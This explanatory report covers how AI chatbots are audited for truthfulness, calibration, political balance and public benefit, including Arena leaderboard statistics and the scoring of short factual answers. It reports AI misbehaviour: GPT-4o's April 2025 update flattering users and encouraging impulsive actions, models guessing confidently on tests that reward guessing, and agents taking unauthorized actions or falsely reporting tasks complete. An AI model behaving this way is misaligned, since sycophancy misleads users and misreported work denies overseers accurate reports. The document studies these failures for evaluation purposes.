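# Evaluating AI systems for truthfulness, balance and public benefit: the metrics and their difficulties

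## The qualities to be measured and the terms of measurement

An AI audit is a structured test, usually by an outside party, of whether an AI system has a quality that its developer claims or that its users, buyers or regulators want. The scores that developers publish mostly measure how well a system performs tasks or how much people like it. An audit for truthfulness, balance and public benefit instead examines whether the system's statements are true, whether it treats contested political and moral views fairly, and whether its use leaves people and society better off. Some governments now ask for evidence on these points, so loose definitions can do damage.

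The system under audit is usually a chatbot built on a large language model. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely extending it. The company that runs the chatbot also begins each conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on tone, role, forbidden subjects and sometimes politics that the user normally can't see. The same model may answer the same question differently under a different system prompt, so an auditor has to decide whether to test the model without a system prompt or the product that people use.

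A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an expert review of 445 benchmarks, treats each one as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Code can check a sum, but a paragraph about immigration needs a grader, which is a person or, increasingly, a second language model that scores the answer against written criteria. These criteria form a rubric, which states what an answer must do to earn each mark.

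### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Truthfulness is the degree to which a system's statements match the facts. Honesty is the degree to which a system states what it itself represents as true, whether or not that is correct. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give both ideas a mathematical form. Let Y be the thing the question is about. The answer y is truthful if and only if Y = y. It is honest if and only if, for every rival answer ŷ,

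P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations)

where P_A stands for the probabilities in the system's own picture of the world. An honest answer, in other words, is the system's best guess.

Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated system is correct on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

An example from Jean-Paul Sartre's "The Wall", cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), helps to distinguish truth, honesty and calibration. Fascist guards in the Spanish Civil War ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, but tells the guards he is in the cemetery to mislead them. Gris happens to be there, so Ibbieta has lied but his statement is true. If he had told the guards what he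 believed, he would have been honest but wrong. A different prisoner might think the cemetery only slightly more likely than anywhere else, yet swear that Gris is there. His answer would be true and his best guess, but he would be claiming far more confidence than he was entitled to. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would give full marks to the lie and the overconfident guess, and none to the sincere error.

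Language models also show this separation between factuality and honesty. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for use in Dutch government, GPT-5 scored highest on factuality and lowest on honesty, although the two scores had a weak positive correlation across all the models tested. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the gap closes for a system with enough information and an accurate enough model of the world, because its best guesses are then always right. Chatbots answer many questions without meeting both conditions.

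Honesty is the harder of the two to test, because the auditor needs to know what the system "believes". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no working definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) work around this by counting an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie. This behavioural definition avoids the question of whether models believe anything in the human sense.

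Measuring calibration requires stated confidences and an answer key, but no access to beliefs. It also requires many answers, because one confident claim that turns out right reveals almost nothing about calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out the usual measures. If C is the stated confidence and Z is the outcome, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, perfect calibration means P(Z = 1 | C) = C. The expected calibration error is the average distance between the two sides of that equation. A system that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer has zero calibration error, but its stated confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to distrust. The Brier score, the average of (C − Z)² over all answers, penalizes this uniform confidence. The system scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3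 × 0.7² = 0.21, where 0 is perfect.

Current models still fall short on calibration, the simpler measure. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 98 out of 100, but its answers were right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that two models beat its human tester, but that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

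Silence complicates all of this. As *Truthful AI* (2021) points out, a system that makes no statements is trivially truthful and trivially honest. Auditors therefore count abstention, which means declining to answer because the system does not know, separately from error. The hallucination rate puts the two together: it is wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly. Take a system that gets 70 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 20/30, or 67%. A more cautious system with 60 right, 5 wrong and 35 declined has a rate of 5/40, or 12.5%, even though it answered fewer questions correctly. (Some studies use the term for wrong answers as a share of everything asked, which gives much lower figures.)

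### Balance, and the questions it applies to

A speaker can also mislead without stating anything false. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's cases, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, and leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. Political answers present many opportunities to mislead in this way. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) lists omission, cherry-picking, slanted framing and selective doubt about sources among the ways to deceive using only true facts.

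Balance addresses this problem on contested questions. It means treating opposing views fairly, but each test defines it differently. Some tests measure even-handedness by comparing the help a chatbot gives to mirrored requests from left and right. Others measure perceived slant by asking readers which side an answer favours. Stray looks for maximum equal approval, meaning the answer that both sides approve at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. People approve an answer by saying that it fairly includes their own view.

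Balance does not apply to every question that people argue about. Measurements settle whether the climate is changing, but not whether carbon should be taxed. A chatbot that gave equal room to the claim that the climate is not changing would mislead its reader about the evidence, so balance would come at the expense of truthfulness. Two people can agree on how far a carbon tax would cut emissions and what it would add to fuel bills, and still disagree about the tax because one cares more about future generations and the other about poor households now. An auditor can't mark either position as correct, but can check whether the chatbot presents each one in a form that the people who hold it would recognise. Stray bases the case for doing so on equal respect for those people, not on an assumption that their positions are equally good.

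Factual questions that researchers have not settled, such as how much a given tax would cut emissions over ten years, fall between the two. They have true answers, but nobody knows them yet. Calibration is the better standard for these questions. The answer should report the range of credible estimates and how firm they are, regardless of which party they favor.

People will dispute how an auditor sorts questions into settled facts and value disputes. An auditor who treats a value dispute as settled fact scores one side's values as the truth, while the opposite mistake rewards a chatbot for hedging about things that are known. Stray's treatment of the flat Earth shows how hard it is to find a clean rule. He thinks it tiresome to hedge for every user about a fact as well supported as the Earth's roundness, but he would include the best flat-Earth arguments for a user who believes them, in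 the hope that the better case wins. The practical safeguard is to record each question's classification, and the evidence for it, before collecting any answers.

Many political questions mix facts and values. A running example is whether voters should have to show photo identification at the polling station. Part of this question is plain fact, such as which documents a particular US state accepts. Part is empirical and harder to answer, such as how far these laws reduce turnout or how much fraud they prevent. The rest is about values, specifically how to weigh the security of an election against the risk of turning away an eligible voter. An auditor can test a chatbot's truthfulness on the state's rules, its calibration on the turnout estimates, and its balance in discussing how to weigh the values. The auditor can also test for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at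 the expense of accuracy or good advice, by checking whether the chatbot's account of the turnout evidence shifts when the user says which party they support.

### Benefit

Benefit is a measured improvement in people's knowledge, decisions, wellbeing or shared public life caused by using a system. Causation is hard to establish, because someone who reads a good answer about voter identification and arrives with the right documents might have managed just as well with a search engine. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore describes studies of human uplift as comparisons with a status quo such as an internet search. Benefit is also distinct from engagement, which is how much people use a product, measured by their time, messages and return visits. Inspecting the answers alone cannot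 establish benefit, because any improvement happens in people.

### Validity and reliability

None of these qualities can be measured directly, as height can. Social scientists call such a quality a construct, and they judge a test of it by its validity and reliability. Validity is whether a score measures the quality it is named after. Reliability is whether the same answers get the same score when graders, runs or wordings change.

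A test of balance might count the words an answer gives to each side of the debate over voter identification laws. Any two graders will get the same count, today or next month, so the test is almost perfectly reliable. But it is not valid, because an answer could give a hundred words to the best case for the laws and a hundred to a weak caricature of the case against, and still score as perfectly balanced.

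Published tests have a similar flaw. Ren and colleagues argue that many honesty benchmarks actually measure accuracy, so a more capable model looks more honest merely because it knows more. Comparing scores across tests can reveal this. Two tests of the same construct should correlate more closely with each other than either does with an unrelated test, by the reasoning of *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). If an honesty test correlates as strongly with a trivia quiz as with other honesty tests, it is probably measuring knowledge. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) adapts another check from economists' surveys of what people would pay for things, which is to test whether what a model says matches what it does.

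A reliable test is not necessarily valid, but low reliability limits validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that the correlation between a test and the outcome it should predict cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1. A test with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore show a correlation of at most √0.40, or about 0.63, even if the outcome is measured perfectly. Repeating a test is easy with a language model because fatigue does not affect its answers. But developers replace models often, and a score that was stable for one version may not carry over to the next.

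### The steps of an audit

An audit has six steps: define the quality, sample the questions, collect the answers, grade them, estimate the error, and report. The US standards agency NIST groups much the same work into three stages in the draft guidance it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

"Is this chatbot balanced?" is too vague to test. An evaluator can instead test whether supporters and opponents of voter identification laws say at similar rates that the chatbot's answers present their view fairly. This narrower question also makes clear what the audit leaves out. The International Network advises evaluators to settle the purpose and the definition first, and to measure the components of a quality separately. In Bean and colleagues' review, 78% of benchmark designers offered a definition, but nearly half of those definitions concerned phenomena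 whose meaning is disputed.

The questions in any test are a sample from the far larger set that people might ask. Bean and colleagues found that 12% of benchmarks took their questions entirely from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27% did so in part. Such samples can be unrepresentative. For example, a mathematics exam designed to be sat without a calculator uses convenient numbers, so a good score on it does not predict how a model will handle awkward ones. Similarly, pollsters' questions about voter identification are tidier than what a worried voter types into a phone before an election. Published questions carry a further risk, because a model may have seen them in training.

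The auditor asks each question several times and in several wordings, and records the model version, the date, the settings and, if known, the system prompt. The conditions should resemble ordinary use. A provider can still change its configuration without notice, which is one reason the International Network recommends comparing early results with other published scores.

Grading starts from the rubric. Evaluators can use an answer key to grade the state's list of accepted documents, but they need judgement to grade fairness to both sides. If an AI model does the judging, the International Network wants its scores checked against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation leads evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score, which is how they end up using word counts to measure balance.

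The auditor then has to estimate how much chance could have affected the result. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 out of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 72% to 88%. The auditor could not conclude from this that a rival scoring 84% on a similar test is better. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

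The report should show what was decided in advance and what changed later. The International Network regards preregistration, or agreeing on the methods and objectives before collecting data, as best practice. For the voter identification question, a useful report would give separate figures for factual errors, abstentions and approval on each side, because in a single combined score, a chatbot's politeness to both parties could offset its misinforming voters.

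## What capability, preference and engagement scores leave out

People who compare chatbots mostly rely on three kinds of score: accuracy on exam-style questions, votes by users who see two answers side by side, and records of how customers use the product. All three are informative, but none directly measures truthfulness, balance or benefit, and each can rise while one of those qualities falls.

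### Exam-style accuracy

In Bean and colleagues' review, 81% of benchmarks scored at least some answers by an exact match with the answer key, and 41% used only this method. It takes little effort and doesn't depend on a grader's taste, but it limits the test to questions with one short right answer. It also favours guessing, because a wrong answer usually scores no lower than a blank.

The review by Bean and colleagues is the fullest check so far on whether such tests measure what they are named after. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these, kept 445, and recorded what each benchmark's creators said it measured, where they got the questions, how they scored the answers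 and what they concluded.

The benchmark review described earlier also found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 29% used only artificial tasks, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in a made-up conversation. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the test measured the intended quality, and 35% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also missed tests that companies release outside academic conferences, some of which developers rely on heavily.

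Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark designers:

- define the quality precisely, and measure its components separately;
- control for other skills that could affect the score;
- choose questions that represent the whole range of the task;
- disclose any reuse of older questions, and its drawbacks;
- check whether models have already seen the questions, and keep some unpublished;
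- report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models;
- study the errors to see what causes them;
- explain why the test is a valid measure of something that matters.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A model can fail a problem because it misreads the text, reasons badly or makes an arithmetic mistake, so they advise testing these skills separately. Models also score markedly lower on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that some were trained on the originals. Even so, the researchers judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. The score becomes misleading when people treat it as a measure of general logical reasoning, and more so when they treat it as a measure of whether a chatbot is trustworthy.

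Developers widen the gap by publishing fewer results for "responsible AI" benchmarks, which cover areas such as safety, fairness and factuality, than for capability benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, compares the published results for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine benchmarks of each kind. It lists results for 36 of the 63 possible capability entries but only 5 of the 63 responsible-AI entries, three of which are for Claude Opus 4.5. The models all date from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones, but the two previous editions of the index reported the same imbalance.

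A developer may have tested a model even where the table has an empty cell. Stanford HAI notes that companies evaluate these qualities internally but rarely publish results on common benchmarks that would let outsiders compare models. Some of the qualities are also hard to measure with one universal score, since a fairness measure designed for a hiring tool may make no sense in a clinic. Even a full table would not cover political balance or whether users end up better off. The nine responsible-AI tests deal mainly with social bias, security, harmful content, short factual answers and manipulation.

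### How votes become a ranking

Voting can cover requests that have no answer key. On Arena, the best-known voting platform (called Chatbot Arena when it launched in 2023), a user types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

The platform could simply rank models by the share of contests they win, but a model that mostly met weak opponents would then look strong. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rate players in sports and online games. It gives every model a strength score S, and chooses the scores that together best predict all the votes. On Arena's scale, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is

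P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

A lead of 70 points corresponds to winning 60% of the time. If model A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 70, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 69% of the time, even if the two have never met. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this inference assumes that the sampled contests are unbiased, that strength is transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C), and that chains of contests connect all the models.

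Small gaps in score mean little. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking for November 16 to 22, 2026, with 1527 points, and that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 entered seventh with 1503. By the formula, the leader would beat the seventh-placed model in about 53 contests out of 100. Fable 5.2 also had the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined the ranking in February. Either the newer model was little better at what these users asked for, or the users could not see the difference.

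Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks next to each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own. The range reflects uncertainty in the vote count but doesn't settle what the votes measure.

### What voters reward

People vote partly on presentation. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which ran the platform, added four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: an answer's length and how many headings, lists and bold passages it contains. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, so 20 extra words count for more between short answers than between long ones. The calculation then estimates how much each feature contributes to winning, separately from the strength of the model.

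Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of lists, the strongest formatting feature. With all four features controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational. A longer answer may win because it contains a worked explanation the user needed, and the correction would then discount some real quality along with the padding.

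The operators have since extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone. A rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. These corrections make the votes a better measure of what users think of the content, but they do not give users the knowledge to judge whether it is correct. Someone who asks which documents to take to the polling station, and sees two confident lists, cannot tell which is out of date. If the wrong list is clearer, it will probably win, even after a correction for length and bold type.

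The political sympathies of the people who vote on answers can also affect preference scores. A supporter of voter identification laws may prefer an answer that favours those laws, so a chatbot that guesses each user's side and plays to it could score as high as one that treats both sides fairly.

### Selective submission to public rankings

A high place on a well-known ranking is worth money, so developers have a reason to aim for it. Singh and colleagues studied two million contests on one such ranking, involving 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies had tested several unreleased versions of a model there and published only the score they liked. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

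Every score contains some luck because it comes from a finite number of votes. A developer that submits one version may have good or bad luck, but one that submits many and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to keep a version whose score was raised by luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

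Arena disputed much of this in a point-by-point reply. It said the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who chooses the best of many scores exploits that noise. The real disagreement is over how much the developer gains. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, and in another, about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes arrive.

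A rough calculation supports a figure nearer to Arena's if the versions are equally good. The intervals in the experiment were about 20 points either side, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average, and this excess would shrink as votes accumulate. But even an 11-point gain would have lifted the seventh-placed model to third in the November 2026 ranking.

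When the versions do differ, choosing the best one also selects for whatever voters like. According to The Decoder, the operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers optimize for millions of people's preferences. That argument is reasonable for tone or readability, since users are the best judges of what they find readable, but it is much weaker for accuracy. Selection can also mean that the ranked model is not the one released. As quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its ranked Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference. Meta had released a different model for download, which Arena then added separately.

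Singh and colleagues also argue that unequal access to users' prompts helps large companies train for the ranking. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the platform's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received about 30%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result does not establish an equal gain in live voting. The result still shows that training can raise one score without much general improvement.

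Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which develops models that Arena ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena has reached $100 million in annualized revenue from paid evaluation.

Arena has adopted some of its critics' proposals but not the main one, a ban on withdrawing scores. Its policy of April 30, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets developers test several private versions of a model and receive the results confidentially. Once a model is public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer that seeks a ranking before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena keeps a public list of the models it retires. The April policy also allowed the developer to choose the system prompt, so the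 ranked configuration could differ from the product. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does not include the sentence about system prompts.

Arena also changed what it measures in 2026. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May it corrected for two biases in votes from ordinary chats. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In October Arena launched an Alignment Index, which tracks how often AI agents take unauthorized actions, attribute things falsely or deceptively report a task as complete. The index adds a measure of honesty to a ranking that began with preference, but only for agents carrying out tasks. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company also began ranking models automatically in July, using AI graders trained on past votes.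 These graders are likely to inherit any preference for style in those votes.

### Product measures and the GPT-4o update

Companies also learn from how their customers rate and use their products. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer when they read it, and only some users click. Session length records time spent, which may be long because the conversation was absorbing or because the chatbot took ten attempts to produce a usable answer. A chatbot that names the right identification document in one sentence would do worse on this measure than one that needs four follow-up questions. People may return to a product for information, for company or out of habit, and a count of return visits does not distinguish between these reasons.

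OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, is the best-documented case of such signals misleading a developer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

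The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because it sometimes favours more agreeable answers. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, so the case does not show how much of the change came from it.

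The update's results on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour, generally looked fine. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of everyone else, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

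The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

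The A/B test correctly showed that people liked the new version. The mistake was to treat this as evidence that the model was good for them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should catch advice that people come to regret, but it would still miss false beliefs that they never discover to be false. OpenAI addressed this gap more directly by promising to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good.

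More elaborate behavioural measures can also be flawed. In June 2026 Arena began ranking AI agents on signals such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. One signal, steerability, originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Models therefore had more chances to score when they made more mistakes, and received no credit for getting a task right the first time. Arena revised the formula in September to count every turn it could judge.

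### When preference and use do indicate value

The case for these measures is that users, unlike an auditor, know what they were trying to do and whether the answer helped. People with a choice also seldom keep returning to a tool that is useless to them. OpenAI similarly says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An auditor who ignored this evidence would be deciding what is good for people without asking them.

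User approval and continued use are better evidence of an AI system's quality when users can find out whether its answers are right. A programmer who asks for a repair to some code can run it within a minute and switch to a competitor if it fails. The programmer also suffers most of the harm from a bad answer. Under these conditions, continued use is good evidence that the tool works. A voter given the wrong list of documents can't test it so quickly and discovers the mistake at the polling station, perhaps weeks after giving the answer a thumbs-up. A user who receives a flattering, one-sided account of the evidence on turnout may never learn of the error, and other people suffer part of the harm through that user's vote.

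If an employer requires people to use a chatbot, their daily use is little evidence of its worth. Even voluntary, repeated use shows only that people expect the chatbot to be worth their time. Use driven by loneliness or habit is harder to interpret, which is why researchers run trials of heavy use and wellbeing. The evidence also weakens when a developer trains a model on the measure, because the model can then learn to earn approval in ways unrelated to usefulness.

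An auditor with access to product data can test whether user approval indicates accuracy. For voter identification, the auditor could take several hundred answers that users had rated, check each against the state's published rules, and compare the error rates of the approved and rejected answers. If the rates are the same, the ratings provide no information about truthfulness on that subject, even if they predict whether customers will come back.

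## Scoring short factual answers: correct, wrong and declined

Truthfulness is easiest to measure on questions with one short, checkable answer, such as "In which year did this state's voter identification law take effect?" A question like "Is the law working?" has no such answer. A grader compares each response with an answer key and marks it correct, wrong or declined. Long answers need another method because they contain many claims. A wrong mark does not show whether the system was honest, since it may have given its best guess.

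Two older tests, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, set the pattern for later ones. Lin, Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA in 2021, with 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The largest models of the time tended to do worst, because they had learned the misconceptions from human writing. The questions have been public ever since, so a high score today may only mean that a model has seen them. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 factual questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. OpenAI counted declined answers separately, but developers have often publicised only the accuracy figure.

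### Three scores from the same answers

Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly. The net score is correct answers minus wrong answers, divided by all questions, so it runs from −100% to 100%. An auditor who thinks errors do more harm than this one-point penalty reflects can subtract L points for each wrong answer, where L is greater than 1.

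Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 680 | 610 |
| Wrong | 220 | 190 |
| Declined | 100 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 61% |
| Hallucination rate | 220/320 = 69% | 190/390 = 49% |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 1 | 460 | 420 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 3 | 20 | 40 |

Model A leads on accuracy and on the ordinary net score, while Model B leads on the hallucination rate and on the net score with the higher penalty. Model A attempted 100 more questions than Model B, and got 70 more right and 30 more wrong. Those extra attempts are worthwhile as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 70/30, or about 2.3 points. Someone settling a bet about a film would probably accept the extra errors, but a voter who might be turned away at the polling station probably would not. Auditors should therefore publish the numbers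 of correct, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can apply the penalty that suits their own use.

The hallucination rate is easily mistaken for the share of answers that are wrong. Model A's rate is 69%, but it is wrong on 22% of all the questions and 24% of those it attempts. Model B is also wrong on 24% of the questions it attempts, so the two are equally reliable when they answer. Model B has a lower hallucination rate because it declines more often when it would otherwise fail.

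### Why models produce wrong answers

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace wrong answers to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Even if every sentence in that text were true, the model would make errors, because some facts follow no pattern. Spelling has patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but other facts about a person don't help it predict their birthday.

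Their proof turns the model into a judge of true and false statements. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random errors. To judge a statement, the researcher looks up the probability that the model would produce it, and labels it true if this exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors. The proof then shows that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − two correction terms

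One correction is the ratio of valid answers to possible errors, which is tiny for a question about someone's birthday. The other measures the model's miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small.

For example, a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the judge labels them all false, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the test. Doubling that predicts an error rate of almost 100% when the model writes an answer, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

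Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a pretrained model's hallucination rate (its errors as a share of all questions asked) should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. If many of the things in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because their training text mentions capitals repeatedly.

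The theorem covers an idealised case in which the facts are random and unrelated to each other. It does not explain every kind of error. For example, chatbots are known to invent references, even though publications usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The theorem also does not mean that a finished product must give wrong answers. A system that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong, and later training can teach a model to give that reply when it is appropriate.

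### Why tests reward guessing

According to Kalai and colleagues, later training doesn't finish this job because developers choose models by their scores on tests that reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, and declining is worth nothing. A model therefore gets the highest expected score by never declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for "I don't know". Even there, that response could score below an answer with factual errors.

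Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. An accuracy ranking therefore puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, which shows that GPT-5-mini's lower score on the ordinary test was due to declining more often rather than to a lack of knowledge.

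A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a model's chance of being right is p and a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)L

Declining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if p − (1 − p)L > 0, which rearranges to p > L/(1 + L). Let t be the confidence above which the auditor wants the model to answer. Setting t = L/(1 + L) and solving for L gives

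L = t/(1 − t)

A penalty of 1 therefore makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With no penalty, answering is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. The rule also explains why Models A and B break even at a penalty of about 2.3. Model A's 100 extra attempts produced a net gain of 70 right answers, and a 70% threshold corresponds to a penalty of 0.7/0.3.

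Exam boards have long used such penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. When the stated penalty is high, as it might be for a question about the load limit of a lift, a model can answer cautiously. When it is low, as it might be for the meaning of an acronym, the model can guess more readily. If the question doesn't state the penalty, the model has to guess how cautious to be.

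They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four models, comparing each model's ordinary answers with those it gave after a simple consistency check. In the check, the model answers the question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it submits the first, and if not, it declines. The table shows the average score per question, without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, no rubric stated | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
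|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, although it also reduced their wrong answers. A developer who judged the check by accuracy would therefore reject it. When the rubric was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

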